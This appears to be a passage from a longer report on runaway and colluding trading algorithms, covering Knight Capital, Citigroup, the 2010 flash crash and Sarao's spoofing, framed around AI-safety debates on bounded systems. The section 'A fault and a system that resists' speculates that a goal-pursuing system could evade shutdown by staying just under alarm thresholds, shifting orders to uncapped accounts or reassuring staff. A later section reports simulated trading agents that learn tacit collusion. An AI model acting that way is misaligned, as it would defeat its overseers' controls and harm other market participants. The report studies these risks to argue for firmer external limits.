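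In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July they installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a colleague to check the work. The flag now started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

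Suppose a customer wanted 300 shares. The eighth server would buy 100 at a time and, without a working counter to stop it at 300, would keep buying until somebody intervened.

### The morning of 1 August

At 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems began sending automatic emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

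At 9:30 the eighth server began trading. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router. Senior staff noticed almost at once that large positions were building up. The account that held them also collected stray trades from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the positions had come from. The monitoring screen did not show account limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

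Technology staff searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which was reasonable because the fault had appeared on the code's first day. But without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of those stocks and had a short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

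| | Total | Per minute | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | 89,000 | 1,500 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 8.8 million | 147,000 |
| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | $148 million | $2.5 million |
| Eventual loss | $460 million | $10.2 million | $170,000 |

These are averages. The later minutes were probably worse than the earlier ones, because more servers were running Power Peg.

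### How the positions became a loss

Knight built the positions in 45 minutes and then had to exit them. It announced the next day that it had done so at a loss of about $440 million before tax (Knight Capital, 2012). In its later results, it reported the loss as $461.1 million including related costs (Finextra, *Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch*).

At the time, International Business Times reported a theory from Nanex, a firm that analyses market data, that the program kept buying at the ask and selling at the bid. In the order book from the start of this report, such a program loses two cents on every share it buys and resells, so it would lose about $4 million trading 397 million shares. Even with a spread ten times as wide, this would explain less than a tenth of the loss.

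Knight's own effect on prices probably cost it much more. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, found that during the glitch, prices rose by about 4% in stocks where Knight built large long positions and fell by about 4% in stocks where it built large short positions. These moves took a day to reverse. Knight bought at prices it had pushed up and sold at prices it had pushed down, then had to trade in the opposite direction.

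Knight also had to keep nearly all the trades. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade. Customers and trading partners lost confidence, and Knight Capital (2012) admitted that the resulting shortage of cash would have threatened its survival. Investors put in $400 million for stock they could convert into about 267 million shares, at $1.50 a share. The firm merged with a rival, GETCO, the following July.

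The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, about what the firm lost every 70 seconds, on average, during the incident. It was the SEC's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

### What would have stopped it, and when

The SEC identified several controls that Knight lacked. The table estimates what Knight would have lost with each one in place, assuming its positions grew at the average pace and it lost 7% of their value, as it actually did. The $100 million cap and the five-minute rule are examples, since the right settings would depend on the firm.

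| Missing control | When it would have acted | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting Power Peg after moving the counter | 2005 | None |
| A second technician checking the installation | Late July 2012 | None |
| Treating the error emails as alerts | From 8:01 a.m. | None |
| Comparing orders leaving the router with orders entering it | At the first excess order | Almost none |
| Enforcing the account's $2 million cap | Within a second | $140,000 |
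| A firm-wide cap of $100 million | After 41 seconds | $7 million |
| A rule to disconnect after five unexplained minutes | 9:35 a.m. | $51 million |

The estimates for the caps are probably too high, because smaller positions move prices less. Even if the exact figures are off, each automatic check would have acted within a minute, while even a quick human decision would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

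The most direct remedy would have been to compare the router's output with its input. Knight's software already had both numbers, and the check would have needed no judgement about markets, because a program with an order for 300 shares should not buy 400.

Some common limits would have done little. A cap on order size would not have stopped the problem because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight's price collar, which kept its orders within 9.5% of the market price, did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, and all 212 were of that kind. Even with that gap closed, the collar would not have blocked orders in stocks that moved by less than 9.5%.

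The previous October, one of Knight's trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million because on Monday morning it was still using data from a weekend test. Knight changed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Did controls improve?

Nearly ten years later, on 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains that the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. Because a data feed had failed, the figure the trader used as a check showed minus 58 million, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed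 traders to override.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Mistaken order | $444 billion |
| Stopped by fixed limits at order entry | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of Citigroup's order. An execution algorithm was spreading the rest over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after trading began. Citigroup lost $48 million, roughly a tenth of Knight's loss.

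Citigroup's limits worked better than Knight's, but its monitoring was no better. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave. The desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders, and its staff called other desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Citigroup's New York desk had capped the total value of such orders since 2013, and the same cap in London would have stopped the whole order.

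Citigroup's order was also much easier for software to catch, since many of its parts were absurdly large. A router fault at the same bank in May 2021 was closer to Knight's. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the safety of large British banks, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that Citigroup had asked its engineers to switch off a check that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the check for duplicate orders. Four months later, the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share. No alarm went off, because the missing check should have raised it, and the exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did. By the time Citigroup's staff stopped the orders, the router had sent 1,066,493, or about half an hour's worth at that rate.

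At both firms, a change to one part of the code had disabled a safeguard elsewhere, and nobody found out until the router was trading live. The two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, more than the mistaken sale had cost it. The case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator.

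Controls on algorithmic trading still fail. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA told large banks to strengthen these controls after finding failures that had led to unnoticed gaps in monitoring and to unintended positions. Nobody outside the firms can say whether such failures have become rarer, because regulators publish the serious ones and firms usually keep private the errors that their trading limits catch.

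### Harm without a goal

Knight's router had no goal of making money and kept no record of whether it did. It was not working toward completing customers' orders in any useful sense either, because it could not detect when they were complete. A simple repeated instruction was enough to bring down a major firm because the router ran very fast, could trade on a huge scale and met no effective limit.

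The loss would have been small if any one of those three conditions had been absent. If the same faulty code had made one trade a second, it would have built positions of about $4.5 million in 45 minutes and lost Knight roughly $300,000. If it had had access to only $10 million of the firm's money, it would have used it up in about four seconds. An enforced cap of $2 million would have stopped it even sooner.

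The router also shows that a narrow system is not necessarily bounded. Its task and actions were narrow, but Knight had not placed adequate external limits on it. Anyone who relies on Drexler's model for safety therefore has to show that firms will build and maintain those limits, as well as keep each service's job small.

Knight's staff could not have checked 1,500 trades a second, but they had 45 minutes to disconnect the router. They had no rule telling them when to do so, and their attempted repair made things worse. Gwern's explanation of the disaster, that no firm in this business can keep many people in its loops, is therefore only partly right.

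Knight's case shows that a system without a goal can do great damage, but it can't show how much more damage a system pursuing a goal could do with the same access.

### Would tracking profit have helped?

Knight had controls that automatically stopped certain strategies in one of its trading groups when profit or loss went beyond a set limit. A similar control might have stopped the router sooner, depending on how the control valued the positions.

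Suppose Knight bought a stock steadily while its own orders pushed the price from $10.00 to $10.40. It would have paid $10.20 on average, so at the latest price the position would show a profit of 20 cents a share, even though Knight could not have sold all its shares at $10.40. Its short positions would also have shown a profit, because its selling pushed those prices down. If every stock had followed this pattern, Knight's accounts would have shown a gain of around $130 million, before trading costs, on positions that were about to lose it $460 million.

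Real prices did not move so smoothly, and trading costs would have reduced the apparent gain. Still, a shutdown triggered only by losses could have acted very late. It would have worked better if it had valued each position at what Knight could get in a quick sale. An alarm for implausibly large profits, like the one in Doss's example at Jane Street, might also have worked.

A more capable agent with the goal of making money would have had a reason to check why it owned billions of dollars of shares. It might have stopped within seconds, which counts in favour of such agents. But it might also have treated the false profit as real and bought more, or kept trading to win back a loss. Counting shares would have solved the problem more reliably, without giving the router a goal.

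### A fault and a system that resists

The problem got worse when Knight's staff tried to fix the router, because more servers then responded to the flag in the same way as before. It may have looked to them as if the router was resisting, but it did nothing to stay connected.

Knight's staff looked for the cause of the fault before stopping it, and the firm lost about $10 million for every minute they searched. In Citigroup's router failure of May 2021, staff cancelled the original client order, which stopped all the smaller orders generated from it, and investigators found the bug afterwards. Because a firm can stop a fault without understanding it, the practical lesson is to disconnect the faulty system before looking for the cause.

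Disconnecting a system might not be enough if it had a goal and could foresee that a shutdown would keep it from reaching that goal. It would have a reason to keep its positions just under the level that triggers an alarm, move orders to an account with no cap, or give staff a reassuring explanation. Its controllers would need a switch it could not influence and records it could not edit.

The two problems also require different standards for checking a firm's limits. Knight capped some trading groups but not its router, and it traded for years before a fault occurred in that gap. A faulty program finds a gap only by accident, so a firm with a few gaps may be lucky for a long time, but a capable system that gained from getting around its limits would search for gaps.

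## What caused the flash crash of 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down on the day when they fell another 5% or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. In the main explanations of this "flash crash", programs did roughly what their owners had set them to do, in a market where each program's trades changed the conditions for the others. Knight's losses two years later, by contrast, began with one faulty program at one firm.

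### Thirty-six minutes

The official account is a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets. It is dated 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The report traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that was worth about $55,000 at the time. The table is based on passages from the report quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash* (2017) and by the economist Donald Marron in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). Times are in New York time.

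| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program begins selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fall below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
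| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back almost to where it was before the drop |

The fund was selling futures to hedge a large portfolio of shares, offsetting some of its losses if the market kept falling on bad news from Europe. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that the press had widely identified the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The company said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

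Individual shares fell furthest after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a set level, and these orders reached the market when few people were buying. Some traded against stub quotes, which were placeholder offers at prices such as one cent that market makers never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled trades that were 60% or more away from the earlier price.

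### How selling produced more selling

A program that sells in proportion to trading volume can increase its own rate of selling, although the rule seems cautious because it sells less when the market is quiet. If the rate is 9% and 100,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If volume then doubles to 200,000, it sells 18,000. Its own sales add to the volume, and so do the trades of anybody who buys from it and quickly resells.

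Between 2:41 and 2:44 that afternoon, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of all trading, but reduced their combined holding by only about 2,000. Most of those trades passed contracts between short-term holders, but the fund's program counted them all as trading volume.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let *B* be the number of contracts that others would trade each minute anyway, and suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times before it reaches somebody who wants to keep it. If volume in one minute is *V*, volume in the next is

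*B* + 0.09 × *m* × *V*

which settles at *B*/(1 − 0.09*m*) as long as *m* is below about 11. With *m* = 1, the program raises total volume by 10%. With *m* = 5 it raises volume by 82%, and with *m* = 10 volume ends up ten times as high. Above 11, volume and sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The model leaves out prices, but it shows how much depends on what other traders do with the contracts, which the fund didn't control.

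The program finished in about 20 minutes. On the three previous days, about 2.4 million contracts had traded in each 405-minute session, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At that pace, selling at 9% of volume would have taken about two hours and 20 minutes. In an earlier, similar sale, the same fund used both human traders and programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

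### The exchange's objections

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, disputed the emphasis on this one sale. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the program sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales.

The program's share of trading could have fallen below 5% even if it followed its 9% target, because the target was 9% of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 contracts, the program would sell 9,000 contracts in the busier minute, or 4.5% of that minute's trading. Volume would have to nearly double every minute to keep the share that low. The low share could also mean that the program fell behind its target because some of its orders were waiting for buyers.

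The fund's share of total volume also understates its importance. A high-frequency trader who sells 1,000 contracts has usually just bought 1,000, so the two trades cancel out, whereas the fund only sold. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Using records that identified every account, Kirilenko and colleagues found that longer-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts during the fall than longer-term buyers bought. The fund's sales were about as large as this gap, so without them there would have been almost no gap, assuming nobody else had acted differently.

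CME Group had an interest in defending its market. If the fund's orders were legitimate, small and adapted to volume, as the exchange said, its argument does not explain why they found so few buyers.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues looked for an explanation among the intermediaries, the traders who buy and sell all day and hold only small positions. Their data covered every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, by more than 15,000 accounts. They identified the intermediaries by how they traded on the first three days, then classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as market makers. The 16 accounts did about a third of all trading.

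The 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, on 6 May or on the days before. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000, worth about $330 million. The fund's program sold $1.9 billion of contracts during the fall alone, so the intermediaries could hold at most about a sixth of them. The rest had to go to longer-term buyers, who needed time or a much lower price, or to traders who bought futures and sold shares to offset them.

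Researchers detected no change in the high-frequency traders' behaviour as prices fell. These traders' positions rose and fell with the price from second to second in the same pattern as on the earlier days, while the market makers' pattern changed. The statistical test for the high-frequency traders covers only 13 and a half minutes, so it could have missed a modest change, but it does not support the common story that their programs panicked or switched off.

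The fast traders could have made the crash worse even by trading as usual. Shortly before the halt, they sold about 2,000 contracts at whatever price buyers would pay, as prices dropped much further. The market makers held their contracts until after the halt. In an early draft of the study, the researchers wrote that the fast traders appeared to have deepened the fall, and compared their rapid trading with one another to passing a hot potato. In the published version, the researchers draw no conclusion about cause from the link between positions and prices, because each affects the other.

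Firms have good reasons to keep their inventories small. In Avellaneda and Stoikov's formula, a market maker that already holds five shares lowers both its bid and its ask to sell them. One firm doing this barely affects the price. When every intermediary holds contracts it wants to sell, they all lower their quotes together and try to sell to one another. Sensible limits at separate firms had a similar effect in August 2007, though over days instead of minutes.

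### Broken links between markets

A big sale in one market usually spreads to others. If the E-mini becomes cheap, traders buy it and sell a fund that tracks the same index, such as SPY. Suppose five linked markets can each absorb the equivalent of 2,000 contracts for every 0.1% fall in price. A sale of 10,000 contracts lowers the price by 0.1% if it is spread evenly across them, but by 0.5% if it stays in one market.

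Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, argue that the usual link between the E-mini and SPY broke down, which left the seller dependent on local buyers. They found signs of this in the fund's own trades. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's online magazine, prices of the same shares also drifted apart across exchanges just before the crash, and the shares where this happened first were the first to crash.

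They call their evidence suggestive, and prices drifting apart may be a result of trouble in a market as well as a cause of it. Their account also has to fit with the finding by Kirilenko and colleagues that other active traders bought most of the contracts that the longer-term buyers didn't want. Those traders were probably selling shares at the same time, so the link between the markets must have worked for at least part of the fall. It could have failed near the end, when the price was falling fastest and a trader who bought in one market risked being unable to sell in the other.

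Researchers have disagreed even about how the fund's program placed its orders. Nanex, the data firm that later studied Knight's trades, argued that the program never sent an order meant to trade immediately, which would mean it only waited for buyers to accept its offers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

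### The trader with the fake orders

In April 2015, the CFTC sued Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis alone in London, accusing him of spoofing, which means placing orders and planning to cancel them before they trade, so that others misjudge how many people want to buy or sell. In the order book at the start of this report, buyers wanted 1,600 shares and sellers offered 1,200. A spoofer could add four orders to sell 1,000 shares each, at prices from $10.05 to $10.08. The book would then show 5,200 shares on offer, and a program that treats such an imbalance as a sign of falling prices would lower its bid. The spoofer could buy from sellers who accepted less because they feared a fall, cancel the fake orders and sell when the price recovered.

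The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes how Sarao hired programmers to automate his sell orders. The software placed four to six very large sell orders, starting three or four price steps above the best offer, and moved them within about half a second whenever the market moved. Sarao started and stopped it with an on-screen button.

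According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes on the day of the crash and changed its orders over 81,000 times, while only 81 contracts traded. The fake orders were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders in the book. Sarao admitted that the fake orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers.

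That admission came in a settlement that also barred Sarao from publicly denying the findings, so it is weaker evidence than if it had been tested at trial. The timing also counts against a large role for Sarao. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall began and five minutes before the bottom. Over the years, the E-mini dropped by a little more than one price step on average while the program was running, whereas a 5% fall is more than 200 steps. Sarao ran the program 3,653 times between 2010 and 2015, and nothing like the flash crash happened on the other days.

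An order can still affect the market after a trader cancels it. Four hours of apparent selling pressure may have made other traders more cautious, and any order has a larger effect when buyers are already scarce. But CME Group (2015) responded to the spoofing charges by repeating its view that the futures market did not cause the crash. Academics who reconstructed the order book to the millisecond also thought it highly unlikely that the spoofing had caused the crash.

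Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud and admitted to gaining at least $12.8 million over about five years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020 after the government praised his help in catching other cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that the bogus trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

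### No single culprit

Most sides of the argument agree on the basic sequence. The market was nervous and buyers were already scarce when a very large sale began. The sale went through unusually quickly, intermediaries took on only a little of it, and prices began to recover after the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

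The records support that view in one important respect, because each suspected cause had been present on other days without a crash. The fund had sold as many contracts before. The fast traders followed the same pattern on the three previous days, and Sarao's program ran on many days before and after. The day of the crash was unusual because all of these causes were present on one afternoon when traders were nervous, along with a selling rule that ignored the price.

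The main open question is whether the crash would have happened without the fund's program. The sale was so large compared with what intermediaries could hold that it is the strongest candidate for a necessary cause, but this can't be tested. It is even harder to tell how much the other causes contributed. If the links between markets failed because prices were falling so fast, their failure made the crash worse but didn't start it.

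### Was it AI with broad goals?

The forum reader who raised trading in the argument about Drexler's model took the crash as evidence that opaque, unsupervised AI with broad goals already existed. The crash supports some parts of that description better than others.

The market as a whole was hard to understand. Regulators took months to explain half an hour of trading, and specialists with excellent data still disagree about it. But the program at the centre of the official account followed a rule simple enough to state in one sentence. Someone reading that rule in advance could have asked what would happen if the program's own trades pushed up volume.

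Supervision was partly missing. People chose the fund's selling program and could have cancelled its remaining sales, but no one approved its orders individually, and no one stopped it during the roughly ten minutes when its selling was helping to drive the price down. Sarao controlled the spoofing software with a mouse.

The claim about broad goals fits the crash worst. The fund's program was not designed to make money or even to get a good price. If it had pursued a slightly broader goal, such as selling 75,000 contracts for as much money as possible, it would have had a reason to slow down as the price collapsed. The high-frequency programs' goals are less certain, because trading records show what a program did but not its objective. Their small inventories and quick trades look like those of narrow programs such as Avellaneda and Stoikov's market maker.

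The crash is therefore poor evidence that competition had already produced persistent goal-pursuing agents. It is better evidence against the idea, which one could read into Drexler, that a world of narrow services is safe if each service is safe. Drexler does not claim this, and writes that rational agents who interact may all end up worse off than they could have been. Anyone who wants to rely on bounded systems still has to explain who will monitor their combined behavior.

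### Traders that learn not to compete

The flash crash was visible and lasted only minutes, but trading programs that learn can also affect one another slowly, without any visible disruption. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou and colleagues simulated a market in which several traders know what an asset is worth and use reinforcement learning to decide how much to trade. The market also has noise traders and a group of investors who buy more when the price is low and less when it is high, without using information about the asset's value. A market maker sets the price, balancing the cost of holding inventory against the risk of setting a wrong price.

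The learning traders use basic Q-learning and remember only the asset's value and price from the previous round. They can't send messages, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

Informed traders make more money if they all trade less. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $1 more than its price, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. If both buy 25 shares, the price rises by 50 cents and each trader makes $12.50. If they compete, each buys about 33 shares and makes about $11.20. But either could cheat by buying 38 shares while the other still buys 25, and make about $14.

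In these simulations, the learning traders ended up earning profits above the competitive level in a wide range of markets, in two ways.

When random trading is light and many investors ignore information, the traders learn a price-trigger strategy. Each trades cautiously as long as the price stays near where restraint would put it. If the price moves much further, they all trade aggressively for a while, which cuts everyone's profit. In the example, a trader who cheats raises the price by 63 cents instead of 50. The other trader can't see who bought, but can see the price. Cheating earns an extra $1.56 once and costs about $1.30 in each round of competition that follows, so it doesn't pay if the punishment lasts two rounds or more. Dou and colleagues describe this as collusion through "artificial intelligence".

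Heavy random trading hides a cheating trader's effect on the price, so the others can't punish it. The traders still avoid competing because of a flaw in how they learn, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose an aggressive strategy earns $24 or $4 with equal probability, for an average of $14, while a cautious one always earns $12. An algorithm updates its estimate of a strategy by averaging the old figure with the latest result. One bad round cuts its estimate of the aggressive strategy from $14 to $9, and it switches to the cautious one. A good round followed by a bad one would raise the estimate to $19 and then lower it to $11.50, so the algorithm would still switch. Once it stops using the aggressive strategy, it gets no new results that could correct the mistake. All the traders make this mistake, so they all trade cautiously and earn more than they would by competing.

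Less noise makes punishment easier but removes much of the learning flaw, so a market change that weakens one of these routes may strengthen the other. In the case of the learning flaw, an algorithm that puts less weight on the latest result is less likely to give up on a good strategy. With a weight of 1% in the example, it would take 23 bad rounds in a row to push the estimate below $12.

Either way, the price contains less information. In the first example, competition moves the price 66 cents towards the true value of $1, while restraint moves it only 50 cents. Dou and colleagues also found that mispricing grew and the market became less liquid, meaning trades moved the price more. When the traders used punishment, their extra profit came mainly from the investors who ignore information, and when the cause was the learning flaw, it came mainly from the noise traders.

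### Would it happen in a real market?

Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. In their simulations, every trader runs the same simple algorithm with the same settings. They say this uniformity helps collusion but isn't essential to it. Real firms use different methods and rarely let reinforcement learning control a whole strategy. They also trade in markets where rules of thumb change before an algorithm could play enough rounds to settle on a strategy.

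The most doubtful step is their answer to the objection that a firm could get ahead by using a better algorithm. They reply that its rivals would then upgrade too, until nobody made much profit, so all of them would rather stay with basic algorithms. By the same reasoning, trading firms would never have raced to cut their reaction times from milliseconds to nanoseconds, but they did. New firms would also have a reason to enter a market where the existing ones were holding back, much as they crowd into profitable strategies.

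Some features of real markets could make collusion more likely. Collusion is easier among fewer traders, and six firms won more than 80% of the London speed races. Firms may also come to rely on the same AI models, as the memecoin accounts did, and so behave alike without planning to. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, a former SEC chair, said high-frequency machines were already behaving cooperatively, but their paper offers no trading records to support this.

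Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", arguing that it means a secret agreement and that the Wharton paper's own summary rules out agreement, communication and intent. The distinction matters a great deal to lawyers, who would struggle to prosecute a company whose software had merely learned to be cautious, but less to investors, who get the same worse price whether or not anyone agreed to it.

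### What a test of one program would miss

If the fund had tested its selling program on a recording of an ordinary day, the program would have sold its 9% of trading volume smoothly and passed, because the traders in a recording can't react. The dangerous loop exists only when other traders buy the contracts and resell them, adding to the volume the program counts.

A careful reviewer could still have found part of the problem without a simulator. The rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling, but the regulators' report warns that high volume may not be a reliable sign of this in volatile times. A price limit would have interrupted the loop even if the reviewer had no idea what other firms' programs would do. The exchange's five-second halt also worked without anyone needing to know the cause, though few other fields have a safeguard that can stop everyone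 at once.

Learned collusion is harder to catch because there is no reckless rule to find. Testing one trading system against fixed opponents would not reveal it, since fixed opponents neither learn to hold back nor punish anyone. In a live market, each system would place modest orders within its limits and earn steady profits, which is what its owner and risk managers want. Detecting the harm requires comparing actual prices with those that real competition would have produced. Estimating those prices would require running many learning systems together, including different kinds, and no firm has its rivals' code. A regulator can see every account's trades, as the CFTC's economists did for the E-mini, but only after the trading is done.

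## Do trading systems stay bounded because it pays or because rules require it?

The law requires several of the limits on trading programs. If firms restrict their programs only for that reason, the programs are poor evidence about what competition favours. To tell whether the limits are also profitable, we can compare firms' practice with what the rules require, and look at periods and markets where the rules did not apply.

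### What the rules demand

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply by July 2011. Its main target was "naked" access, in which a broker let a customer, often a fast trading firm, send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity without any checks by the broker. The broker was legally responsible for orders it might not know about. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent orders worth $720 million.

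The rule requires a broker to run automatic checks on orders before they reach the exchange. The checks must block orders that would break a preset credit or capital limit or that look like mistakes. The broker must control the checks itself, so a customer can't loosen them, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule covers trading with the broker's own money as well as customers' orders. The broker can choose the settings, provided they are "reasonably designed".

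The EU's standards regulate firms' internal practices more closely. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, requires firms to test trading algorithms away from live trading and to set limits on their orders and positions before using them. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each "substantial update", and the firm must record who made and approved every material change. While an algorithm trades, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor it in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once with a kill function.

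Set against the five features from the start of this report, the rules leave a good deal open.

| Feature | US market access rule | EU standards |
|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Broker blocks orders beyond preset limits | Firm limits assets, orders, positions and trading venues |
| Memory and planning | No restriction | No restriction |
| Who sets the goal | No restriction | No restriction, but the algorithm must not behave in unintended ways |
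| Who may change the strategy | No restriction | A designated person authorises substantial updates |
| Who can stop it | Broker, through checks it controls | Staff, through monitoring and the kill function |

Neither set of rules requires a person to approve individual trades. The US rule would allow a program that rewrote its own strategy every hour, as long as its orders passed through checks it could not alter. But since 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers under the SEC, has required the staff mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying a broker's share-trading algorithms to pass an exam and register. That requirement is based on the assumption that people do this work.

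The EU comes closer to forbidding a persistent goal-pursuing agent. A firm would break the law if such an agent made a substantial update to itself without authorisation. But the articles on testing and approval don't define "substantial". A firm might treat a nightly retraining of the same model as routine, though it could hardly do the same if an agent replaced the firm's whole forecasting method.

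This difference between the US and the EU allows a rough test. If only the law keeps people in charge of strategy changes, firms would probably give software more freedom in the US than in Europe. Firms' public descriptions of their practices show no such pattern. Jane Street in New York and Man Group in London both say that people decide which models go live. The test is weak, though, because large firms trade in both regions and may find it cheaper to follow the stricter standard everywhere.

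### Trading before the rules

Trading programs were already narrow before these rules existed. Prediction Company was running fixed programs by 2000. In the flash crash of May 2010, six months before the SEC adopted its market access rule, the 16 high-frequency accounts trading the E-mini kept their combined holdings as small as on calmer days. The rule would not have covered this trading anyway, because the E-mini is a future and the rule applies only to securities such as shares and options, so these traders had their own reasons for keeping their positions small.

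Many firms also had limits outside their strategies. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that in many cases brokers' existing controls should already satisfy most of it, particularly where firms traded with their own money. The SEC may have overstated this, since regulators like to show that a new rule will be cheap, but the rule did follow what the SEC understood to be the industry's best practice.

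Naked access is the main evidence that trading systems stay bounded because rules require it. Some customers wanted it because every check adds delay, and some brokers accepted customers' assurances that they had their own checks. Competition over speed was therefore weakening one of the limits that keep a program bounded. According to FINRA's *Market Access*, the market access rule has effectively ended the practice.

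A trading firm might skip a check that is worth having because others would bear part of the loss. Suppose the check costs the firm $1 million a year in trades lost to faster rivals, and that without it there is a one-in-200 chance each year of a runaway program that loses $460 million, as Knight's did. The average loss is $2.3 million a year, so the check is worth more than it costs. But a firm with only $100 million of capital can't lose more than that, so its own average loss is $500,000 a year, and its broker and others bear the rest. That firm has a financial reason to skip the check unless someone else requires it.

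If the same firm had more than $200 million of its own at risk, it would want the check to protect itself. This may be why large firms that trade with their own money often go beyond what the law requires. Virtu accepts slower trading in exchange for tighter controls, and Jane Street has separate teams write overlapping checks. When a customer has little capital, a broker or regulator has to insist on the check.

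Rules alone have not made firms careful. Knight Capital was subject to the market access rule for more than a year before its software ran out of control. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, examiners still find brokers that let an exchange set the financial limits on their orders instead of setting their own.

### Trading on blockchains

Programs that trade on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, work under far fewer rules. On the Ethereum blockchain, anyone can trade through exchanges that are software. No broker checks the orders, and nobody has to authorise or monitor a trading program. New transactions often wait in public view until whoever assembles the next block of the ledger decides their sequence. A program can detect a pending trade and pay a higher fee to go ahead of it.

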